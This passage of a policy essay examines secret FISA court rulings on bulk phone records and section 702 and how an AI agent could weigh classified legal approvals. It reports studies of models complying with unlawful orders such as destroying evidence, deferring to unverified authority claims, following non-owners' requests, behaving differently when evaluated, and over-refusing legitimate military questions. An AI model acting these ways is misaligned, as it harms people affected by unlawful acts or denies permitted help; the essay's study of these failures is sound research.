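The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme and concluded in January 2014, by three votes to two, that section 215 did not authorise it. The majority's main objections came from the text:

- When the NSA collected the records, they had no connection to any particular FBI investigation.
- If every record is relevant because one of them might be, the word sets no limit.
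- The orders made companies hand over new records every day, and the statute did not provide for that.
- The statute let the FBI obtain records, but the NSA was receiving them.

The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

In May 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reached the same conclusion about the statute in ACLU v. Clapper. It could hear the case because the leaked order covered a Verizon company whose customers included the American Civil Liberties Union, so this time the plaintiffs could prove that the government had their records. Writing for a unanimous panel of three, Judge Gerard Lynch reasoned that the government was treating its whole campaign against terrorism as a single investigation, which made the words "authorized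 investigation" meaningless. The statute's exclusion of threat assessments would make no sense either, he wrote, since the FBI could gather everyone's records before it had anything to assess. He also rejected the argument that Congress had ratified the government's reading, because many members and all of the public did not know about it. The panel did not decide the constitutional question.

If the FISC was wrong, one-sided hearings cannot be the whole explanation. William Pauley, the trial judge in the same case, heard the ACLU's arguments in full and still upheld the programme in December 2013. A month after the Second Circuit ruled, Congress banned bulk collection but allowed six months for the change. Judge Michael Mosman of the FISC authorised the programme for that period, writing that he disagreed with the Second Circuit. Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, sided with the Second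 in 2020. The Supreme Court never took up the question.

Defenders of the programme often cited the number of judges who had approved it. In January 2014, the Director of National Intelligence's office announced that 15 FISC judges had approved it on 36 occasions. But a judge who renews an order that colleagues have already signed a dozen times, on papers from the same lawyers, does not consider its legality independently. An agent should therefore treat the 36 approvals as a few judgments at most. Until August 2013, none of those judges had fully explained why the statute allowed the programme.

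### When the court caught the government

The FISC has also ruled against the government in secret, when no outsider could have pressured it. In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been breaking the rules for phone records from the beginning. Each day a computer compared incoming records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the reasonable suspicion standard. The agency said it had thought the standard applied only to records already in its archive.

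Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". In March he found that the agency had violated the safeguards so often that this part of the system "has never functioned effectively". He made the government seek his court's permission for almost every search, a requirement that lasted until September. The NSA admitted that nobody there had fully understood how the system worked.

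Judge John Bates found something similar in October 2011. He was reviewing surveillance under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a 2008 provision that lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. Once a year the court reviews the procedures by which agencies choose targets and handle what they collect, but it does not approve each target. In May 2011 the government told the court that when the NSA intercepted traffic on internet cables, it sometimes picked up bundles of messages in which only one concerned a target. Bates estimated that the NSA was acquiring as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year. He held that the procedures for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. He approved the programme again in November, after the NSA had tightened the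 procedures. He also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme.

Both judges were willing to rule against the government, but they could do so only after the government had told them what it was doing. Until then, the court had approved programmes that did not work the way the government had described them. An official who told an AI agent in 2008 that judges had authorised the alert list might well have believed it, but would have been wrong.

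The agent could have found the fault in 2006 if it had known the terms of the court's order. It would have had both the alert list and the list of approved numbers, and could have compared them in seconds. Some facts hidden from judges are visible to the system doing the work. An agent that defers to courts therefore has a reason to insist on reading the conditions of a ruling, even if it never questions the judge's view of the law.

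### Outside lawyers and published rulings

The USA Freedom Act of 2015 tried to address the one-sided hearings with its panel of outside lawyers and the secrecy with its rule on publishing significant opinions. A judge facing a new or significant legal question is supposed to appoint one of the lawyers unless the judge finds that inappropriate.

The outside lawyers have made some difference. In 2018 they argued against the FBI's rules for searching section 702 data for Americans. Judge James Boasberg agreed that the rules were inadequate, in part because the FBI did not separately record which searches concerned Americans. The review court upheld him on that point, and the public could read his ruling a year after he issued it. According to a 2026 staff report from the oversight board, PCLOB, outside lawyers must now take part in every annual review of section 702, and members of Congress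 may attend the court's proceedings, within limits.

A company that opposes the government can have more at stake than an appointed lawyer. Section 702 lets the government demand help from any "electronic communication service provider". In 2022 a company argued that it was not one, and the FISC agreed. The review court upheld the decision in 2023 and left it to Congress to change the definition. The company's business is redacted in both published opinions, but The New York Times reported in 2024 that it ran a data centre for cloud computing.

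In April 2024, Congress expanded the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Critics pointed out that the new definition could cover an office landlord or a cleaning company. The Justice Department promised the Senate that it would apply the definition only to the type of company in the court case, but that type was classified.

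The secret here was a limit on the government's power, whereas the secret in the phone-records case was a permission. An agent that read only the 2024 statute would conclude that the government could make a landlord plug in the government's equipment. It would then help draft the demand, breaking a promise whose contents it could not read. The promise is also not a law, so a later attorney general could drop it.

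| Ruling | Result for the government | Who argued the other side | When the public could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk internet records, 2004 | Won | Nobody | 2013 |
| Phone records, 2006 | Won | Nobody | 2013 |
| Searches of phone records, 2009 | Lost | Nobody | 2013 |
| Bundled internet messages, 2011 | Partly lost | Nobody | 2013 |
| FBI searches for Americans, 2018 | Partly lost | Outside lawyers | 2019 |
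| Definition of a provider, 2022 | Lost | A company | By 2024, redacted |
| Search filters, 2026 | Reportedly lost in part | Outside lawyers, by law | Still secret in late November 2026 |

These seven rulings were chosen for their importance, so they are not a fair sample of the court's work. But in them, whenever the government lost without an opponent, its own lawyers had first reported the problem. On the purely legal question of how far a statute reaches, the government won when nobody opposed it and lost when a company did. An agent deciding how much weight to give a FISC ruling should therefore check whether anyone argued the other side, which the docket would usually show.

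### A secret ruling during the 2026 renewal

The last ruling in the table concerns the meaning of "query", another ordinary word. Since 2024 the law has required approvals, written reasons and records when the FBI searches section 702 data for an American. On 17 March 2026 the FISC ruled on software filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without these steps. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites press reports that the court found that narrowing results to one American's messages counts as a search for that person. The court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters but authorised another year of collection, and the Justice Department reportedly appealed. The Brennan Center points out that the department had shut down an earlier FBI filter of this kind in 2024, and that the NSA and CIA were reportedly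 using similar tools.

An agent relying on public law could have handled this case. The statute defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve the contents of the collected data, and an American's email address typed into a filter looks very much like such a term. If an official had told the agent that filtering was not querying, it could still have asked for the approval and the written reason, and the secret ruling would have supported that request.

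The government's figures depend on the same definition. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that over 99 per cent of the bureau's queries were compliant, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that searches not logged as queries escape the audits and the annual count. If the FBI logged 1,000 queries, 990 of them proper, and ran another 500 improper searches through a filter without logging them, it could report 99 per cent compliance even though only 66 per cent of its searches followed the rules. The number of filtered searches is not public, so nobody outside the government can calculate the real rate.

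Klein (2026) testified to senators in January in favour of renewing section 702. He said that nobody had documented any intentional abuse of it since it began, and that Congress had enacted dozens of reforms in 2024. He could be right about intention, since an analyst may use a filter without realising that the law treats it as a query. But an order can be illegal whatever the motives of the person who gives it. Goitein (2026) told senators the same month that section 702's expiry date gave them a rare chance to reverse a drift towards warrantless surveillance.

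Congress had until 20 April to renew the section. The main dispute was whether officials should need a warrant to search the data for an American, and the courts themselves disagree about that. The Second Circuit held in 2019 that each such search has to be reasonable in its own right and may need a warrant, while the FISC has held repeatedly that the programme's overall safeguards are enough. The renewal then went as follows:

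- On 17 April the House rejected a five-year renewal and blocked one of 18 months. Kim (2026), in *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*, reported that 20 Republicans helped to block the second. The House then agreed to an extension until the end of the month.
- On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal without a warrant requirement, by 235 votes to 191. It had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate would not accept. The next day both chambers settled for 45 more days, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).
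- On 11 June the House voted down another short extension by 218 to 198. Democrats refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting Director of National Intelligence. Section 702 lapsed the following day.

Members cast these votes without a public version of the March ruling. Wyden (2026) urged fellow senators to read a classified letter about it in the Senate's secure office, again warning them about a ruling he could not describe in public. The law gave the government 180 days to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. In July, the attorney general, Todd Blanche, told senators that he expected to release it early, but the deadline passed on 13 September and the ruling was still secret in late November.

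The lapse of Section 702 has changed little so far, because a transitional rule keeps existing court authorisations in force until they expire on 17 March 2027. An agent that checked only the statute's expiry date would have wrongly stopped work in June. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, but he wanted a quick renewal in case companies began to refuse to cooperate. Senator Mark Warner thinks the section can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. Some supporters have the annual defence bill in mind, but 27 groups have objected that this would deny members of Congress a separate vote on warrants.

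The public is still better placed than it was in 2011. Press reports and senators' letters have revealed that the ruling exists and roughly what it is about. In 2024, Congress also added a 180-day limit to the 2015 publication rule, and this set a deadline for the ruling's release. But the officials who missed the deadline faced no consequences, and they missed it during the debate for which the ruling mattered most.

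### Language models and section 702 data

The court's published rulings contain some rules for automated systems, though they don't call them AI. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a student note in the Texas Law Review, collects these rules. In 2023 the NSA rewrote its procedures to separate "processing" from querying. The definition of processing, as quoted in the note, covers any machine-initiated action "designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" the data. An action stops being processing once it presents information to a person, or once a machine makes real use of the information without human involvement. The court approved the distinction because, it reasoned, sorting data intrudes on privacy far less than reading or using it does. As an example of use without human involvement, the court described an algorithm that put an American on a no-fly list, which would do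 harm even if no person had looked at the data.

In 2024 the court approved a classified CIA tool that mines data as it arrives. The tool returns nothing until an analyst chooses to use it and enters a query. According to the note, both agencies' systems appear to resemble a search engine built on a language model, which matches messages by meaning as well as by words. That is a reasonable guess, but the government has blacked out the description of the technology.

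Any query must have a foreign intelligence purpose, use terms that are not too broad, and rest on a fact-based reason that the analyst writes down before searching. The note concludes that AI cannot run queries itself, because it could not justify a search without first looking at the protected data. But a current model could take a tip from outside the database, write down why the tip justified a search, and then run the search, much as an analyst does. If the court wants a human to make each query, the procedures will have to require it.

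The gap on the other side of the definition is larger. Suppose a model reads every message as it arrives and labels some of them "organising a protest". As long as nobody sees or uses the label, this arguably counts as processing. An analyst then asks for all the messages with that label that mention a foreign embassy. She has made a query and needs a reason for it, but she has not typed any American's name, and the special rules for searches about Americans depend on terms like that. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* warns that a model can in this way find a person whose messages never use the word "protest".

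AI models also weaken two other safeguards, according to the same article. Agencies generally have to delete unreviewed data after five years unless an official certifies its intelligence value, but a model can write these justifications faster than any official can read them. Reports replace Americans' names with labels like "USP1", but a model given enough reports may work out who USP1 is without the formal request that would leave a record.

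Just Security reports that any ruling by the court dealing specifically with AI remains classified. *Claude and the Constitution*, written by former officials and published in Just Security, says Congress should ask whether anyone has given the court a full description of the AI systems in the section 702 programme. What happened in 2009 and 2011 makes that a sensible question. No court reviews the data that agencies gather abroad under Executive Order 12333, so an AI agent working on it could never be shown a ruling.

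An agent that follows the published rules would label and index section 702 data when told to, but would not search it without a named analyst's written reason. If an official replied that a classified ruling had dropped that requirement, the agent would be unable to check the claim against published law, as it would have been in 2006.

### The phone records in 2006, with hindsight

With public law only, the agent would probably have refused to process the phone records. It could have found three of the oversight board's objections in the statute's public text, which tied records to an investigation, named the FBI as the recipient, and did not provide for daily deliveries of records that did not yet exist when the judge signed the order. Because section 215 referred to grand juries, the agent would also have read the cases on their subpoenas. The best case for the government was United States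 v. R. Enterprises (1991), in which the Supreme Court allowed a subpoena unless there was "no reasonable possibility" that the category of material would yield something relevant. Taken literally, that test would allow a subpoena for a database of every call in the country. But in 1994 Michael Mukasey, a trial judge in New York who later became President Bush's attorney general, had thrown out a subpoena for executives' entire hard drives because they would contain irrelevant files.

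Given that evidence, an estimate of 60 per cent that an appeals court would find the programme unlawful looks about right. Two appeals courts did, and their reasons rested on the public text, not on anything Snowden revealed about how the programme worked. The leak mattered because it gave the plaintiffs standing. If the agent had instead been asked to predict how the FISC would rule, it should have expected approval, and the FISC did approve the programme.

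The refusal would also have done little harm, judging by the board's finding that the programme had made no concrete difference to any investigation of a threat. But nobody could have known that in 2006, less than five years after the September 2001 attacks, and officials would have told the agent that its refusal put lives at risk. An agent designed to treat wrongful refusal as a serious error might have complied.

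Showing the agent the file would not have changed much. The file held Howard's order, which contained no reasons on the disputed point, and the government's memorandum, which nobody had answered, so the agent would have had to write the opposing argument itself. No judge explained the programme in full until August 2013, nearly three months after The Guardian had printed one of the orders.

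## Whether an AI can judge a legal opinion it cannot see or verify

In the phone-records case, the agent would have had to write the argument against the programme itself, because nobody else had written it. Doing that well takes several abilities, which researchers mostly test separately. The agent has to read public law correctly, decide how much an official's mention of a hidden opinion should change its mind, and notice bad reasoning in the opinion if someone shows it. A model may read statutes very well and still defer to anyone who cites an authority.

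### Reading public law

AI models have improved quickly at legal exams. According to the workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. On LegalBench, a leading collection of legal tasks, GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5.

Results are more mixed on tasks closer to a lawyer's daily work. In *PLawBench* (2026), no model led on every task, and the GPT models sometimes cited repealed or outdated statutes. An agent judging the phone-records order by public law would have applied the wrong standard if it remembered section 215 as it stood before Congress rewrote it in March 2006.

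AI models answer legal questions much more accurately when they can look up the law. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions, written by an AI model, about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 70.5 per cent correctly from memory and 97.5 per cent when given the right documents.

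Two tests cover military law. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), the best models answered about 95 per cent of the questions correctly. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, scored almost 90 per cent, so the questions probably test knowledge of the rules more than judgment in hard cases. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *WARBENCH*. They gave nine models 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked what to do. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the law of war at 92 per cent of the points where the law limited its choices, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85 per cent. The three smallest models scored between 31 and 38.5 per cent. In most violations, the model had not identified the rule as applicable. Three of the tested models also scored the answers, using checklists from military lawyers, so the top scores deserve some caution.

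A model can also give different answers about the same law and facts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave models 500 disputes distilled from real cases and asked which side should win. The leading models of the time sometimes changed sides when asked the identical question again. Those models are now old, but *Prompting from the bench* (2025) also found unstable interpretations when a question was reworded with nearly the same literal content.

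Molfetta and colleagues changed only the format of some standard law questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 87 per cent to 52 per cent when the correct answer was that none of the options was right. When the researchers deleted the question and left only the four options, the model still picked the right one 65 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Part of its usual score therefore comes from recognising what a correct answer tends to look like.

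Some legal questions may have no single correct answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes this point about judges who consult chatbots, such as Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means. Experienced judges disagreed for years about the word "relevant" in section 215. When interpreting such a word, an agent should give a probability, and its designers should check that the probability stays about the same when they reword the question.

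### Weighing a claim that an opinion exists

No published experiment appears to have tested how an AI agent responds when an official says that a classified legal opinion permits its task. The closest studies concern other kinds of authority, and most found that models defer too readily.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studied models, most of them small and open, that approve or block the actions of other AI agents. Nine models approved an average of 53 per cent of 250 unsafe actions when nobody claimed authorisation, and 73.5 per cent when someone claimed it without support. Labelling the claim as verified raised approval only slightly further, to 76.4 per cent. An explicit instruction to reject unverified authorisation helped some models, but others still accepted unverified claims or began to refuse legitimate requests.

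Hu also found that the warning "unverified" often disappears when AI models summarise messages or shorten their own notes. At an agency, this could happen without any dishonesty if one agent records that an official mentioned an OLC opinion nobody has checked, and the next agent reads that OLC has approved the work. Hu proposes storing a claim's status as separate data attached to it, which would fit well with the register in the access design.

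Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested eight models on trivia questions in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. When a note attributed a wrong answer to a verified source, seven of the models abandoned between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers they had previously got right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, so the weakness is not inevitable. Kumar and Chopra also found that, inside several models, deference to sources is partly separate from agreement with users, and that suppressing one left much of the other in place. An agent trained to contradict officials could therefore still defer to official documents.

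How an official presents a legal opinion may also affect an AI's judgment. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies in which models agreed more with people who sounded certain or claimed a relevant role. Some agents barely check whether the speaker has authority. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, including one that led to the disclosure of 124 email records, and refused only requests that looked overtly suspicious.

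However, believing a verified source is usually sensible, and an experiment in which the endorsements are wrong counts only the cases where that trust is mistaken. An agent under secret law needs to believe true claims more often than false ones. Hu comes closest to measuring whether models do this, and his results are discouraging, but the models he tested are much weaker than the ones an intelligence agency would probably use.

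### Resisting a bad opinion after reading it

Showing the agent a classified opinion is useful only if the agent can disagree with it. Molfetta and colleagues measured something similar by giving models altered legal documents and instructions that allowed them to disregard any text that seemed misleading.

| Model | Correct from memory | With correct documents | With altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
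| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Gemini knew the answer to most of these questions without help, but it did worse than guessing when given the altered documents. The two models in the table that scored highest with correct documents scored lowest with altered ones. Molfetta and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason at length are better at justifying whatever they have just read.

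The experiment is harsher than the access design in one respect, because it supplies a doctored statute and no true copy to compare it with. A lawyer would go wrong under those conditions too. Under the access design, an agent reading a classified opinion would have the genuine statute and could check every quotation against it.

In the torture memos, Yoo and Bybee argued for a strange reading of a real statute rather than relying on a forged one. *DLawBench* (2026) is closer to that problem. It tests models as lawyers in long consultations with clients. The models tended to adopt the client's view of the dispute and support it with sound legal knowledge, without checking whether it was true. An AI agent working for a government agency has the agency as its client, so an agent with this habit would behave like another lawyer writing the opinion that officials want.

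### Obeying a superior who asks for something plainly illegal

An agent that refuses only manifestly unlawful orders needs less legal skill, but it must refuse reliably. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor messages at an imaginary company, whose chief executive then told them to destroy evidence of fraud and of violence against an employee. Each model was tested ten times. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, never complied, while the other twelve complied at least half the time. Those twelve complied without any appeal to a secret legal opinion, though the study used only one scenario and some models may have recognised it as a test.

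*The Dictatorship Eval*, a post on the Free Systems newsletter, reports a March 2026 test of five leading models on 138 requests that would serve an authoritarian project. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted many of the direct requests. All five models were very compliant when a request looked harmless and only the surrounding work revealed its purpose. Most of the work given to an agent in a real seizure of power would probably take that form.

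Putting the law in an agent's instructions is not enough to make it comply. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants and found large failures under pressure from managers, employees and financial incentives. Stating the penalty for a violation could make compliance worse, because it led the models to compare the costs and benefits of breaking the rule. O'Keefe and colleagues define an AI henchman by that reasoning, which appeared here in ordinary commercial models.

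*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a post by the testers, reports how often 16 models did things that their makers' policies forbid. The rate varied widely between models, from 2 per cent of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for Grok 4.3.

### How much an approval should change the agent's mind

Even an agent with all the abilities these tests measure would have to know how good the lawyers are before it could use their approval properly. The numbers in this example are invented.

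An agent receives 1,000 doubtful orders. Judging by public law alone, it gives each a 20 per cent chance of being lawful, and it is right on average, so 200 are lawful and 800 are not. The lawyers approve 95 per cent of the lawful orders, which is 190. If they are careful and approve only 5 per cent of the unlawful ones, they approve 40 of those. The chance that an order with a genuine approval is lawful is then

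190 / (190 + 40) = 83 per cent.

If permissive lawyers approve 60 per cent of the 800 unlawful orders, they approve 480, and the chance that an approved order is lawful falls to 190 / 670, or 28 per cent.

In the example with the careful lawyers, suppose officials report every genuine approval but also claim approval for a fifth of the orders the lawyers did not approve. The lawyers left 10 lawful and 760 unlawful orders unapproved, so officials make false claims for 2 lawful orders and 152 unlawful ones. In total, the agent hears of approvals for 192 lawful orders and 192 unlawful ones.

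| What the agent learns | Lawful orders | Unlawful orders | Chance the order is lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only public law | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Genuine approval, careful lawyers | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| Genuine approval, permissive lawyers | 190 | 480 | 28% |
| Bare claim of approval, careful lawyers | 192 | 192 | 50% |

These differences would affect whether the agent acts. If its designers think wrongful obedience is four times as bad as wrongful refusal, it should act only when the chance of legality is at least 80 per cent. A genuine approval raises the chance that high only if the lawyers approve fewer than about 6 per cent of unlawful orders. If the designers think the two mistakes are equally bad, the agent can act on a genuine approval even if the lawyers approve up to about 24 per cent of unlawful orders.

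Confirming that an approval is genuine raises the chance that the approved action is legal from 50 to 83 per cent when the lawyers are careful, but only from 26 to 28 per cent when they are permissive. It would be worth finding out which kind of lawyers an agency has before it builds a register of opinions.

The agent initially gave the phone-records order a higher chance of being lawful, about 40 per cent. With the same invented rates, a genuine approval from a careful reviewer would raise that to 93 per cent, and one from a permissive reviewer to 51 per cent. An agent with the stricter threshold would process the records if the reviewer was careful and refuse if the reviewer was permissive, even though the order and the public law were the same.

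Secrecy hides two rates that the agent needs: how often government lawyers approve unlawful acts, and how often claims of their approval are false. To measure the first, someone has to see both approvals and refusals and judge legality independently. Outsiders see neither in full, and the opinions that become public are a biased sample. Outsiders can't count false claims of approval either. The agent would have to use its designers' guesses, which could affect its judgment more than its knowledge of law does.

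The rates would also change over time. A new administration may replace careful lawyers with permissive ones, and officials who learn that an agent accepts unsupported claims have a reason to make more. An agency could reduce the uncertainty without releasing any opinions. It could publish how many requests its lawyers approve and refuse, and how often audits find that an official cited an approval that did not exist.

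### Why hidden facts are harder to judge

The agent has less to work with when officials hide facts than when they hide an interpretation of a statute. If only the interpretation is hidden, the agent still has the statute's text, which a secret opinion cannot change. It can list the text's possible meanings, look for cases that support each one, and predict how a court would rule.

By contrast, the agent cannot learn from the law on killing an enemy in wartime whether the man in a particular house is planning an attack. It can work out which facts would make the strike lawful, but it has to rely on the official's honesty and on sources it never sees to know whether those facts are true. It may catch a bad argument by reading carefully, but it cannot tell that way whether an informant lied. OLC's lawyers had the same problem with the CIA's description of Abu Zubaydah.

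Missing facts weaken a model's judgment more generally. Li and colleagues removed between 20 and 80 per cent of the sentences from their scenarios and reported a catastrophic loss of performance, though a human planner missing most of the briefing would also do badly.

The agent can better judge a legal opinion when the hidden facts are in data it handles, as with the National Security Agency's alert list. For other facts, the most it can do is make a named person answerable for them.

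### The junior official who hears the same thing

A junior analyst whose superior tells her that the lawyers have cleared an order is in much the same position as an AI told the same thing. She cannot read the legal opinion, and in 2001 even the National Security Agency's general counsel could not read such an opinion. She would probably do the work, and few people would blame her.

She does have some information that the agent lacks. She knows whether this superior tends to exaggerate, and whether a colleague asked to be moved off the project. She can speak privately with someone in the general counsel's office. The agent has read far more law, but it may start each task knowing nothing about the people involved.

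Officials can also put the same order to an agent many times. If a model refuses an order nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance that it complies at least once. A human analyst who had refused the order would recognise it the next time. An agency could protect its agents against repeated attempts by recording each refusal and letting it stand until a named person overrules it.

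An agent should therefore ask for more evidence than a junior analyst would before it relies on an approval it cannot see. It also loses little by asking, because it has no promotion at stake.

### The cost of refusing and the cost of helping

An agent that refuses too much fails people who are doing lawful and dangerous work. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate military questions that veterans of the US Army and special forces helped to write, and reported outright refusal rates as high as 98.2 per cent. Refusals were rare in *ARMOR 2025*, where Qwen 3 Next 80B, for instance, refused only 1.7 per cent of the questions. The rate clearly depends on what the testers ask. But the few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to concern grave matters, such as when soldiers may open fire and how they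 must treat detainees. A soldier who gets no answer to a question about detainees may be more likely to break the law.

Frequent refusal is not a sign of good legal judgment either. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent, yet Claude had the better record of compliance. The refusals followed the topic rather than the law. The commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was similar. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes a related habit of refusing to help people get round rules that are unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. An agent with that habit might enforce an unlawful directive against the person trying to resist it.

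Helping with unlawful acts harms people outside the government, who under secret law may never learn what happened. The phone-records programme ran for seven years before the public heard of it. A wrongful refusal usually comes to light at once, because the official who wanted the work will object, and a person can often take over. This difference favours refusal when a person can do the work in time and the harm of a mistake would be hard to undo, as with a planned killing. It favours obedience when only a machine is fast enough, as in defending a ship against missiles, but such an order seldom depends on a secret reading of a statute.

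Many orders fall between these cases. A search of phone records for a bomber who may strike tonight could save lives, and the agency can delete the results if the search turns out to be illegal. Designers might reasonably let the agent run a narrow search for one night on a named official's written authority, but require more before it searches everyone's records every day. A wrongful refusal also carries a political risk, because an agency that loses patience may switch to a model that never refuses, which would remove the check.

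### The experiment that would settle most

The most useful experiment would test whether a claim of secret approval makes an agent more accurate or only more obedient. Researchers could write pairs of similar orders, one lawful and one not, under invented statutes. They could not use the torture memos, because models have probably read the memos and the criticism of them. A panel of former government lawyers would decide which orders were lawful before seeing any opinion about them.

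The agent would then receive each order in several forms: with no approval, with only a claim of approval, with an approval that a register confirms, with a sound opinion attached, and with a flawed opinion attached. The researchers would choose how often the imaginary lawyers approve unlawful orders and tell the agent the rate. With the rates in the example, a good agent's estimate should be close to 83 per cent for careful lawyers and 28 per cent for permissive ones. An agent that said 90 per cent in both cases would be responding to the word "approved" and ignoring the rate. The agent's responses to the attached opinions would show whether it can tell good reasoning from bad when both come from the same office.

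Testers would need to repeat each order many times in different wordings, because a single answer reveals little about a model whose answers vary. Junior lawyers should take the same test, since an agent that does poorly may still do better than the people it would work beside. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that models may behave lawfully during evaluation and differently later, so the testers should hide the orders among ordinary work.

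A university could run this test without any classified material, but the result might not apply to specialised models such as Claude Gov, so an agency would have to repeat it on its own version. Even then, the test would show only how the agent handles the rates it is given. To find the real rates, an inspector general would have to sample the lawyers' approvals and refusals and ask cleared lawyers from outside the office to judge each plan without knowing whether it had been approved.
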